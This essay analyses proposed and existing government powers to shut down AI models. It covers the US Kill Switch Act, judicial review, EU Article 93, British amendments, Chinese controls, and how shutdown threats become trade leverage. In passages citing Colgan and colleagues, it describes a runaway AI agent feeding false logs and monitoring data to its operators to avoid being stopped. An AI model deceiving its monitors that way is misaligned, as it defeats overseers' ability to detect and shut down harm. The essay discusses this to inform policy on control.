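The table follows a hypothetical incident in which agents on a hosted model attack hospitals and the provider doubts that its model is responsible. The Kill Switch Act's deadlines are real. The five hours for carrying out an order are about what Anthropic needed in June, and the other times are guesses.

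| Hours since the attack began | Judge after the order (Kill Switch Act) | Judge before the order (Anthropic's draft) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Investigators trace the attack; the provider keeps the model running | The same |
| 10 | The Secretary orders a shutdown | Commerce starts preparing its case |
| 15 | The model goes offline | The attack continues |
| 22 | The outage continues | Commerce files its evidence |
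| 34 | The outage continues | The judge grants the order |
| 39 | The outage continues | The model goes offline |
| 58 | Last chance to ask the Secretary to reconsider | The outage continues |
| 178 | Latest time for the Secretary's answer | The outage continues |
| 1,450 | Last chance to ask the D.C. Circuit for review | The outage continues |

In this example the judge adds 24 hours. Suppose the attack does $5 million of damage an hour, so that if officials are right, waiting costs $120 million. Suppose also that an outage costs users $1 million an hour, and that a court hearing the case afterwards would take ten days to end a mistaken one. A mistake then costs $240 million. If p is the probability that officials are right, acting first is better when

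p × 120 > (1 − p) × 240

which means that p must be above two-thirds. This is a much higher bar than the 4% in the earlier example because the alternative here is to wait a day, not to do nothing. If the later review took only three days, a mistake would cost $72 million and p would need to be above 37.5%. So the case for letting officials act first depends heavily on how quickly a court can correct them, and the Kill Switch Act leaves that open. The calculation also flatters judges, since it assumes they would refuse every mistaken order and grant every sound one.

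Getting a court order may take less than a day. In June 1971 the government asked a federal judge in New York to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and got a temporary order the same day. But lawyers can describe a newspaper article to a judge in a few minutes, while evidence that a particular model is behind an attack may take hours to assemble and longer to explain. Colgan and colleagues also warn that a capable AI system could feed false monitoring data to the people watching it. A judge who sees only the company's records would then have good reason to refuse the order.

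The delay matters only when the company refuses to act. OpenAI stopped its own test runs in July without any order, and most companies would do the same if someone showed them that their model was attacking hospitals. A company that refuses is either behaving badly or sincerely thinks the government is wrong, as Anthropic did in June. A neutral judge is most useful in the second case, but officials in a hurry may not be able to tell the two apart.

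In July the slow part was finding out who was responsible, so one more day in court would have made little difference.

### How far judges defer

American judges tend to accept the government's view of whether a security danger exists. They look harder at whether the law permits what officials did and whether the procedure was fair. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court said that courts have traditionally been reluctant to intrude on the executive in national security affairs unless Congress has specifically provided otherwise. Congress could therefore tell judges to look closely at shutdown orders, but the Kill Switch Act gives them no standard to apply.

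The TikTok litigation is probably the best guide to how a challenge to an order would go. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The law sent all challenges to the D.C. Circuit, the same court the Kill Switch Act uses. TikTok filed in May, the D.C. Circuit upheld the law in December, and the Supreme Court affirmed unanimously in January 2025, deferring considerably to the government's predictions about what China might do with users' data. The case took just over eight months on an accelerated schedule. The June 2026 order lasted 18 days, so a challenge at that pace would have been decided long after it ended. A court can suspend an order while it considers the case, but the same deference would favour the government in that decision too.

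Companies do better when they challenge the procedure. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by Chinese nationals, to sell wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit ruled in 2014 that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The ruling is a useful precedent for a company that receives a shutdown order based only on verbal evidence, but it took nearly two years and did not cancel the president's order.

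In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told courts to stop accepting agencies' readings of ambiguous laws just because those readings were reasonable. If a Secretary claimed that an ordinary jailbreak was a "loss-of-control scenario", the D.C. Circuit would therefore decide for itself whether the term covered it. The court would probably still defer to a factual claim backed by classified evidence, such as a claim that a model had concealed something from its monitors.

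When the government needs a court's approval before it can act, it bears the burden of persuasion. In the Pentagon Papers case, the government argued that publication would endanger national security, but it lost in the Supreme Court fifteen days after it first went to court. The First Amendment protects newspapers unusually strongly against orders not to publish, and an AI company might get less protection. Still, an official who must persuade a judge before acting has to prepare a better case than one who can act first and then ask the judge to defer.

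Existing export law makes a shutdown harder to challenge than any of the other arrangements do. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the Commerce Department's decisions under it from the ordinary statute for reviewing agency action. A company can still argue that an order violated the Constitution or exceeded the department's powers, but it can't make the usual argument that the decision was arbitrary.

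### The "internet kill switch" of 2010

Congress had much the same argument about the internet in 2010. That June, Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced a cybersecurity bill that would have let the president declare a national cyber emergency and impose emergency measures on the operators of critical networks. Opponents called it an internet kill switch. Lieberman reinforced that criticism when he told CNN that China could disconnect parts of its internet in a war and that the United States needed to be able to do so too.

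The sponsors replied that the president already had a cruder power. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets a president who proclaims a war or threat of war close "any facility or station for wire communication". For radio, a proclaimed national emergency is enough. Congress added the power over wires, meant for telephones and telegraphs, in January 1942, weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The sponsors argued that a president with a more precise tool would be less likely to use section 706. Lieu's office now makes a similar argument about the June use of export law.

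The 2010 bill was more careful than the Kill Switch Act about how long emergency measures could last. They would have lapsed after 30 days unless the president renewed them, and a committee amendment would have required Congress to approve any extension beyond 120 days. The bill was weaker on judicial review, because a revision that December would have barred courts from reviewing the government's list of critical systems.

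In January 2011, Egypt's government cut off most of the country's internet during mass protests. The three senators introduced a new version of their bill in February, which stated that no US official had the authority to shut down the internet. That version didn't pass either. The statement came too late to change the bill's reputation, and it was hard to reconcile with the sponsors' account of section 706.

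In 2010, opponents blocked a new power with an expiry date, but Section 706, which has far looser limits, is still law. Critics of the Kill Switch Act could end up with the same result, because if every AI bill fails, Commerce keeps the export power it used in June. The 2010 opponents had a fair point, though, since the sponsors wanted to add the new power without repealing the old one. The Kill Switch Act has the same fault, because nothing in the draft stops Commerce from sending another export letter when Homeland Security cannot show a covered incident.

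### Who should hold the power

An executive official can act within hours, receives intelligence that nobody else sees, and answers to an elected president. But the same president also conducts trade talks and military alliances, and may have quarrels with particular companies, so the official could always use a shutdown order for other purposes. Homeland Security is a somewhat safer choice than Commerce, because the Secretary of Commerce runs export controls and the investigations behind many American tariffs, and could be handling a shutdown order and a trade demand at the same time. Commerce does have the government's specialist model testers, but it could lend them to another department.

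An independent agency, with leaders who serve fixed terms and whom the president can't dismiss over a policy disagreement, would have less reason to use a shutdown as leverage in negotiations. None of the main US proposals would create one. Such an agency would be slow to set up and would depend on other agencies for intelligence. Its independence might not last, because since 2020 the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to protect agency heads from dismissal.

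A court is the hardest of the four to use for coercion, because judges don't negotiate tariffs. But judges can't start a case, have no engineers and see only the evidence the parties bring. A judge could check that officials have grounds for the order without being able to tell whether they left something out.

Leaving the decision with the company removes the government's leverage, at least formally. Public opinion is less of an obstacle to Kennedy's approach than supporters of the Kill Switch Act imply. Ted Lieu's office cites polling in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability, but companies would have that capability under either bill. The weakness of Kennedy's approach is that a company loses money when it stops its own model and may be the last to accept that anything is wrong. In the example from Colgan and colleagues, the runaway agent gives its operator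 false logs, so the operator has no reason to act.

Officials can also pressure a company that controls the switch. They reportedly did this by telephone on 12 June, before any letter existed. Anthropic refused, so the government had to issue a written order. A company more dependent on government contracts might have agreed, leaving no order for a court to review or Congress to ask about. Foreign customers would have seen only a company withdrawing its own product.

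For the first few hours of an emergency, there is no good substitute for an executive official. The case for letting that official decide alone weakens each day after that, as the evidence becomes easier to examine and the outage does more harm. Under the Kill Switch Act, however, the Secretary has as much power on day 100 as in the first hour, and the company has fewer ways to object.

### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

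None of these bills has become law. The Kill Switch Act was introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 on 23 July and had stalled by September. Kennedy tried to pass the AI Emergency Button Act on 16 September by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions. Anews reports that Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead, and that Kennedy rejected the idea as another delay.

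Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. Five days later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of three Senate proposals. President Trump had meanwhile called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and suggested that existing law was enough. Existing law includes the export power, which has fewer checks than any of the bills would impose.

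Bills that have not passed will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats won both houses in November and will control the agenda, but they will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override a veto. Anthropic's draft has no bill number, and the company has said it will revise the text.

California may move sooner. On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a panel of experts to draft an AI safety guide and consider a kill switch for advanced systems, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026). Two years earlier he had vetoed a bill requiring companies to build one. The new order requires only a study, and federal law could override it. Ya Libnan reports that the Senate negotiators were also discussing a ban on states enforcing their own rules about some AI risks.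 Because Anthropic and OpenAI are both based in San Francisco, a state order to stop one of their models could affect its users everywhere.

The White House has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September AI companies signed an accord with Trump on "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for AI in general. Reuters reported on 3 December that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor might find a faulty off switch before an emergency, but a voluntary accord can't compel a company to use one. If a company ignored its auditor's warning, the administration would have to rely on persuasion or another export letter.

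## What other governments can shut down

The American proposals matter abroad because the companies they would cover serve users worldwide. Most other governments can block a leading model in their own country, but they can't shut it down, because its weights, servers and staff are elsewhere.

Suppose agents running on a model hosted by an American company are attacking hospitals in Spain. If the person running them has a Spanish account, a European order to stop serving European customers would end the attack. If that person is in Brazil, the order wouldn't stop the attack, which would still reach Spain over the internet. The hospitals would also lose a model that might have helped them investigate the break-in. An order from Washington to the provider could stop the attack in both cases, but it could also take the model away from everyone.

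A government that can shut down an AI service only within its own market has little leverage over other countries, because most of the people who lose the service are its own residents. It can still put pressure on a foreign company that wants to keep its customers there.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission, the EU's executive body, ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its supply, withdraw it or recall it, according to the official text in the Commission's *Article 93*. This power has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*, so the Commission could not have used it when Fable 5 came out in June.

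Although Article 93 uses the word "request", the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one. Under another article of the Act, the maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €50 billion a year, that is €1.5 billion.

National authorities enforce most of the Act, but only the Commission, through its AI Office, can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, as JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* explains. The office can test a model itself or appoint independent experts, and the European Commission's *Article 92* says it can request access to the model through an API or even to the source code. The Commission can therefore gather its own evidence instead of relying on a rival company's complaint.

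The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU. A withdrawal is far more drastic, yet Article 93 requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably expect good evidence for a withdrawal too, because EU law generally requires official measures to be proportionate.

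The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk promises to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the matter. Anthropic's dispute with the Commerce Department ended similarly, but through private letters. Article 93 sets no deadlines and has no emergency procedure, so it looks better suited to a long argument over safeguards than to stopping an attack in progress.

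Article 93 has no appeal provision, but the EU treaties let a company ask the General Court in Luxembourg to annul a Commission decision addressed to it. Unless the court suspends the decision, it normally stays in force during the case, which can easily take more than a year. A provider would first have to show that a "request" has legal effects, which should not be hard given the fines.

When the provider is American, the power covers its European business. Under the Act's definition, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use "on the Union market", whether or not customers pay. Anthropic could comply by blocking European customers and keep serving everyone else. Providers from outside the EU generally have to appoint a representative there, so the Commission would know where to send the request.

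The Commission's power to restrict a model is much weaker when nobody offers that model in Europe. OpenAI never meant to release the research model involved in the July breach, so the Commission would have had no European supply to restrict. An article on Mondaq, a legal news site, raises a similar doubt about the Act's powers over high-risk AI when a system hosted outside the EU does harm inside it.

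### The British amendment

In the first half of 2026, the British Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed adding an emergency power to a cybersecurity bill. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Sobel, 2026) would allow regulations to give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system running in one.

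The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system in a data centre had helped to compromise an important computer network, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. This test avoids two faults of the AI Kill Switch Act, because the minister would not have to wait for deaths and could not act on a trivial incident.

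The amendment also covers how to carry out an order, which Colgan and colleagues found neglected elsewhere. Data centre operators would have to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure channel to the minister and hold regular exercises. After a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening.

Within seven days of an order, the minister would have to give Parliament the reasons and try to arrange a debate in each House. If an operator seemed to be disobeying, officials could close the premises or turn the systems off themselves. The operator could then go to the High Court, which could cancel the requirements and award compensation. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that data centres could challenge a shutdown in the High Court, but the amendment grants this specific right only when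 officials use those enforcement powers. An operator that obeyed the order would probably have to rely on ordinary judicial review. Like the Kill Switch Act, the amendment sets no expiry date.

Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, supported the amendment partly on the grounds that it would help if someone were developing superintelligent AI in Britain. That is doubtful, because the amendment covers systems available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to providers of essential services, so a developer could argue that a model still in private testing is exempt.

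Eleven MPs from several parties backed Sobel. In September the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar mechanism in the House of Lords, and on 11 September the government rejected the idea. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models at home would not stop people elsewhere from developing or misusing them. The spokesperson added that companies were responsible for making their products safe. Officials were still considering narrower measures.

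The objection is right about models hosted abroad, as the Spanish example shows. But Sobel's amendment was mainly about systems running in British data centres, where the government can send inspectors. Critics cited in Arab48's *بريطانيا ترفض مقترح "زرّ إيقاف" للذكاء الاصطناعي في حالات الطوارئ* (2026) make the stronger point that some AI-driven attacks took months to discover and were largely over by then. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in the same debate that it was better to have such switches than not, but that British politicians should concentrate on persuading the United States to slow AI development.

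The government's position did not formally stop the amendment in Parliament, but by November TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* described the proposal as gone.

### Ordering the customer to stop

The British government rejected a general kill switch but sought power over suppliers' customers. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported on 4 September that ministers were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security. The government's amendments to the cyber bill, in the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026), would let a minister order a provider of essential services to disable or stop using a particular supplier's products, wherever in the world the supplier was based.

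With this power, a minister could order a British water company to stop using an American model, while the American provider went on serving everyone else. The minister would have to consider the order necessary and proportionate to a risk to national security, consult the water company and the supplier where practicable, and publish a summary of the reasons. The minister could skip or limit the consultation and the summary on national security grounds, and could forbid the water company to reveal that the order existed.

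British telecommunications law gives ministers a similar power. In 2022 they used it to order 35 operators to remove the Chinese company Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Cancelling an AI subscription is much quicker than replacing network equipment, but the power would still do little against a runaway AI system attacking a water company from outside.

*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the government went further in October, with a new clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and sanction those that refuse. Smith objects that Britain depends on American and Chinese models, and cites research that companies delayed or withheld 7% of releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Smith blames regulation, which is plausible, though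 the percentages alone don't show the cause. A provider can avoid British demands by leaving the country, an option it doesn't easily have with American demands.

Existing British export law gives ministers a power closer to the one Commerce used in June. The Export Control Act 2002 does not mention AI, but according to Mondaq's article, controls made under it cover software and technology with both civilian and military uses, which could include an AI model. The law mainly covers transfers out of the country, so it would not directly stop a British company from using a British model, although the company's staff abroad might lose access.

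In principle, then, Britain could cut off foreign users of a British model, but it has few to cut off because, as Smith notes, it has no general-purpose AI developer of its own. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company, and it is unclear how far British export law would apply to models it helps build.

The provider of an American model can shut the service down remotely even if the model is hosted in Britain. The British government could order the data centre to stop running the model, but could not easily make the provider keep it running.

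### China's powers at home

Under rules in force since August 2023, Chinese regulators can order a provider to suspend an AI service offered to the public if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The cyberspace regulator can have foreign services blocked in mainland China if they break the rules.

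China's Cybersecurity Law lets the authorities temporarily restrict network communications in a particular area during a major public security incident, if the State Council, China's cabinet, approves. This could isolate a runaway AI system, along with everything else that uses the same connections.

China's national emergency plan, revised in early 2025, also includes AI security among the risks it covers, and an official safety framework published that September discusses loss of human control. It is much less clear who would order a runaway model stopped, or how quickly. China's rules on AI services deal mostly with unlawful content and data, and the framework is only guidance.

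A company can appeal against an administrative order or challenge it in court. But Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, and a developer would take a considerable risk by suing over a security decision. Officials may rarely need a formal order, so the published rules probably understate their power over companies based in China.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's list of controlled exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counts 14 that would be banned from export and 26 that would require a licence. The ministries took comments until 15 November and were then to announce a final version.

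China's draft AI export controls cover the weights and source code of the most capable models. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes thresholds of two trillion parameters (individual weights) or a global top-ten ranking on measures such as performance, usage and safety. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is one of the models large enough to qualify. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026) adds a third threshold of 10^26 computing operations.

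The two accounts differ on which models the controls would cover. The Straits Times says that a model would have to meet a technical threshold and be trained on "important data", a Chinese legal term for data whose leak could endanger security or economic stability. Shivam treats either condition as sufficient. If Shivam is right, the draft covers many more models.

The draft would treat running a covered model on servers abroad as exporting it, though a Chinese company using its own foreign servers might get a licence automatically. According to Shivam, the Chinese commerce ministry told Reuters that access through websites, apps and APIs would remain outside the restrictions. Lutnick's June order did almost the reverse by treating foreigners' access to a hosted model as an export.

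The ministry says it wants to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure and keep AI under human control. Outside analysts also see the controls as a tool for trade disputes. In The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026), Wendy Cutler of the Asia Society said the controls would give Beijing more say over how much is exported and where. Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics cautioned in the same article that controlling an export usually does not mean banning it.

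Under the part of the announcement that took effect at once, exporters must register any transfer of the 40 technologies, including those already under way. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the list and thinks Beijing wants better information before it decides what to license. Officials will also learn from the registrations which foreign companies are obtaining the technology.

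### The four governments compared

In all four places, an executive body makes the first decision under existing law. Exact numbers of foreign users are hard to find, since even Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign. The last column of the table therefore describes who would lose access instead of giving a number.

| Power | Who decides | On what ground | Review | Foreign users cut off |
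|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: export letter, used in June 2026 | Secretary of Commerce | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence; emerging technology essential to national security | Narrow: mainly claims that the order is unconstitutional or exceeds the department's powers | Potentially every foreign user of a US-hosted model |
| European Union: Article 93, in force | European Commission | "Necessary and appropriate" | EU courts, usually after the order takes effect | Almost none outside the EU |
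| United Kingdom: Sobel's amendment, rejected by the government | Secretary of State | Reasonable grounds to believe that an AI-related compromise poses a catastrophic risk | Report to Parliament within seven days; courts | Those served from British data centres, until the provider moves the work |
| United Kingdom: orders to customers, proposed | Secretary of State | National security risk from a supplier | Public notice, which the minister can limit; courts | Almost none |
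| China: suspension of a service, in force | Cyberspace regulator and other authorities | Serious violation, or refusal to correct one | Formal appeal, with little chance of success | Formally none, but a provider based in China could hardly refuse a wider order |
| China: export controls, draft of October 2026 | Commerce ministry and provincial authorities | Model above a technical threshold | Formal appeal, with little chance of success | None immediately; future users could be refused the weights |

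### Whether open weights leave China with less power abroad

China currently has less power than the United States to switch off models abroad, mainly because its leading developers publish the weights of many of their models. If Beijing ordered Moonshot to shut down Kimi K3, customers using Moonshot's servers would lose the service, but a bank in Jakarta running a downloaded copy would not. The best American models are mostly hosted, so if the bank relied on one of those instead, an order from Washington could cut it off within hours.

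Some Chinese models also run on American servers. The Straits Times mentions that the Chinese developer Z.AI offers its models through Amazon's cloud service. If the weights are public, Beijing may not be able to stop Amazon from running them, but the US government might be able to. Customers who use a Chinese model this way face some of the same risk of an American shutdown as customers who use an American one.

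Beijing has more control over future models. If it refused to let Moonshot publish Kimi K3's successor, the bank could keep its copy but would gradually fall behind competitors with newer models. It might also miss fixes for faults in the old one. This pressure would work slowly and be nearly useless in an emergency, since the copies already abroad would keep running.

The draft seems to let publishing continue. It exempts open-source technology and research already in the public domain, and the government has promised simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for other exports involving open-source AI. But officials can usually stop granting licences automatically. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with five to ten trillion parameters, far above the draft's threshold, so the next generation of leading Chinese models could easily need permission.

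Strict controls on weights could eventually give China more power to cut off foreign users. If Chinese companies could still offer their best models online but could no longer publish the weights, foreign customers who wanted the newest version would have to use the companies' servers. Beijing could then order those companies to cut off a particular country, as Washington already can with American providers.

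## How a shutdown power becomes leverage over countries and companies

Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly on the communications network behind international trade and planned to use it to disrupt its enemies' economies. Farrell and Newman (2019) cite this as a precedent for what they call weaponised interdependence. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the term as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others. Farrell and Newman developed the theory for bank payments and the internet. It fits hosted AI models fairly well, although customers can usually leave a model more easily than a bank can leave the payment system.

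### How a network becomes a weapon

As a network grows, most of its traffic tends to concentrate in a few hubs. A payment service, for example, is worth more to a bank when other banks use it, and a big operator can often serve each customer more cheaply than a small one. Companies build the hubs for commercial reasons, and governments later realise that they can give those companies orders.

A government with authority over a hub can read what passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one or a few people could watch everyone else. The government can also cut people off from the hub or penalise them for using it, which is the chokepoint effect. A government needs three things to produce a chokepoint effect:

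- The hub is very hard to avoid.
- The government has physical or legal authority over the hub. If several governments share that authority, they may have to act together.
- The government's own laws and institutions let it order the hub's operator to cut someone off.

The condition about laws and institutions explains why the United States had not used the internet in this way when Farrell and Newman wrote. It had authority over many of the hubs, and by one estimate 70% of the world's web traffic passed through Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia. It could make companies hand over data, but it had no domestic laws or institutions for making them cut off a whole country. Successive administrations had also largely committed to keeping online commerce free of government control, and they thought an open internet was good for American business and for democracy abroad.

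Fishman (2026), in *How to Fight an Economic War*, adds that the government must be able to hurt the target without hurting itself much. China earned about $3.4 billion in 2024 from exporting rare earths and magnets made from them. US Geological Survey researchers cited by Fishman estimate that losing 30% of the US supply of one rare earth, neodymium, could reduce American output by more than $600 billion.

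### Whether hosted models meet the conditions

Hosted models are weakest on the condition that the hub be hard to avoid. Fishman thinks a country needs a near monopoly, like that of the dollar, which is used in almost 90% of currency trades. No AI company comes close. However, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all subject to the US government, so a customer who moves from one to another is no safer from an order aimed at the customer's country. The customer would need a non-American provider or an open-weight model to escape such an order.

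Many customers have already found an alternative to American models. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, report that Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter lets customers send requests to many models, so its users are probably among the quickest to switch. A hospital that has spent a year testing and approving a product built on one model would take longer to switch.

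Models also lack the network effect that protects a payment system. A bank that leaves the main system can no longer easily reach the banks that stay, but a hospital can change its model without waiting for other hospitals. It would still have to rewrite software, repeat tests and possibly accept a weaker model.

An older, weaker model may be good enough for drafting letters, but in cybersecurity a small gap in capability can be decisive. The Straits Times' *AI has granted America vast new powers*, reprinted from The Economist, gives the example of an attacker with version 5 of a model and a defender with version 4. If version 5 finds just one more flaw, the attacker gets in. Running a substitute model also takes computing power, and the article estimates that the United States has perhaps 15 times as much of it as Europe.

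Fishman's example of medical masks shows what happens when a dominant supplier can be replaced. In January 2020 the United States imported about three-quarters of its masks from China. China then restricted exports, and American shops ran out. Within a year American factories had quadrupled their production of N95 masks. Fishman concludes that masks were never a true chokepoint, but the shortage still did harm while it lasted. For a company with its own servers and a downloaded model, an AI outage would be like the mask shortage, but milder. A country with few data centres is worse off, more like a rare-earth buyer waiting for a new mine, which typically takes nine years to start production.

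Hosted models easily meet the condition about authority. The United States needed Europe's help to cut Iranian banks off from international payments in 2012, but it can send Anthropic a shutdown letter without any other country's help. Its control is less complete further up the supply chain, since American AI depends on Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories. *The Weaponized World Economy* (Farrell and Newman, 2025) argues that the United States is now discovering what it is like to have this kind of leverage used against it. An ally that lost access to American models could threaten to withhold something in return, but few allies have something to withhold.

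The legal mechanism that was missing for the internet in 2019 seems to exist for AI, because Commerce used it in June. Commerce's legal theory is doubtful, but a threat can work before any court has examined the theory behind it. Anthropic complied within hours, and a country that depended on the models would have had to decide how to respond long before any ruling.

The fewer customers a shutdown affects, the more it hurts the target relative to the country that orders it. According to The Economist, 80% of Anthropic's consumer use is overseas. An order against all foreigners would be disastrous for the company, but one against a country with 1% of its customers would directly cost it only about 1% of its sales. A small country is therefore easier to threaten than a large one, even if both depend on the same models.

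The panopticon effect could make threats more precise. A provider's billing records show which foreign banks and ministries use its models, and how heavily. Officials who obtained those records could estimate how much an outage would cost a country before threatening it.

### When a target gives in

The bargaining can be worked through with a few invented numbers. Suppose that an outage costs the target country $50 million a day until its users have switched to another supplier, and that the sender demands a concession worth $300 million to the target. The target should give in if

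daily cost × days needed to switch > cost of the concession

The break-even point is a switching time of six days. A target that needs ten days to switch would lose $500 million by refusing, so it yields, while one that needs three days would lose only $150 million and therefore refuses.

This assumes the target is sure the sender will carry out the shutdown. If the target is unsure, it should multiply the cost of the outage by the probability of a shutdown. The table uses the same invented costs.

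| Days needed to switch | Cost of an outage | If the threat is certain | Probability above which the target yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $150 million | Refuses | None |
| 6 | $300 million | Could go either way | None |
| 10 | $500 million | Yields | 60% |
| 30 | $1.5 billion | Yields | 20% |

So a very dependent country may give in to a threat that it thinks will probably never be carried out.

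Threats also lose force once the outage begins. Suppose the target that needs ten days refuses at first and starts switching. After five days it has lost $250 million that it can't recover, and holding out for the remaining five will cost another $250 million. Conceding would cost more than that, so it should hold out. The sender can win only in the first four days. After that, prolonging the outage harms the target without giving it a reason to yield.

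Whether a threat is credible depends on what carrying it out would cost the sender. Suppose a four-day shutdown could win a concession worth $300 million to the sender, whose AI companies would lose $10 million a day in sales. The shutdown would cost $40 million, so it would be worthwhile if its chance of success was better than about 13%. But if it also frightened customers elsewhere into cancelling $500 million of contracts, the sender would lose money even if the target was certain to give in.

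Officials may not weigh a shutdown threat by its effect on the whole country, because the AI companies lose the sales while the government gets the concession. A threat that makes no sense for the American economy might still make sense to trade negotiators, especially if they dislike the company that would lose customers.

The target also has to consider future demands. If it expects the sender to demand another $300 million next year, and switching now would prevent that, giving in costs $600 million. The target that needs ten days should then refuse. A sender therefore has to convince the target that there will be no more demands, which is difficult if the sender can issue a new order in an afternoon.

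### Iran's banks and Ukraine's satellite images

No government has yet publicly threatened another country with the loss of a frontier model to win a concession. The closest evidence comes from cases in which governments or companies cut off other services.

The best-studied case is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to send each other payment instructions. By 2016 it linked about 11,000 financial institutions in more than 200 countries. In February 2012, according to Farrell and Newman, a US Senate committee backed a measure to allow sanctions on SWIFT if it kept serving Iranian banks. The next month the EU banned messaging services to the Iranian banks it had sanctioned, and SWIFT, which is based in Belgium, disconnected them.

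Iran faced a clear demand to limit its nuclear programme, and the pressure appears to have helped. Reconnecting its banks to SWIFT became a central issue in the negotiations and was part of the 2015 nuclear agreement. But reaching that agreement took more than three years, and Iran was under many other sanctions at the time, so it is hard to say how much the loss of SWIFT contributed.

The second attempt went worse. After President Trump left the agreement in 2018, the US threatened SWIFT with sanctions, and SWIFT again disconnected major Iranian institutions despite the EU's objections. SWIFT said publicly that it was protecting the stability of the financial system. Less than eight years later, the United States was at war with Iran.

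A cutoff in March 2025 worked much faster. The US government pays for commercial satellite images and shares them with partner countries through a programme called Global Enhanced GEOINT Delivery. Ukraine used the images to follow Russian troops and assess damage. On 7 March Maxar, the American company that supplies the images, confirmed that the US government had suspended Ukraine's accounts, according to DW's *US company Maxar blocks Ukrainian access to satellite imagery* (2025). Maxar told Arab News that its other customer programmes were unaffected.

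In a brief official explanation quoted in AFP's *US halts commercial satellite imagery access for Kyiv* (2025), a government spokesperson described the suspension of imagery access as temporary. But *Russia attacks Ukraine's energy supplies as US cuts its access to satellite*, an Associated Press story reprinted by Value the Markets, reports that the cutoff came days after Washington had suspended military aid and intelligence to make Ukraine accept a peace deal. On 11 March, at talks in Saudi Arabia, Ukraine agreed to a US proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States resumed its support that day, UNITED24 Media reported. Users had regained access to the images by 12 March, according to The Kyiv Independent.

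The suspension looks like successful coercion, since the demand, the loss and the concession all came within a week. But Ukraine was also losing weapons and intelligence, so cutting off the images alone may have had little effect. The government was also withdrawing something it had paid for. Ordering a company to drop a paying foreign customer is a bigger step, although the customer would notice little difference. A national kill switch could cut off one country's AI accounts in a technically similar way.

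### Microsoft's disputed cutoffs

Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), in February 2025. In May the Associated Press, citing court staff, reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider (Quell, 2025, *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*). Khan's British bank accounts were also blocked.

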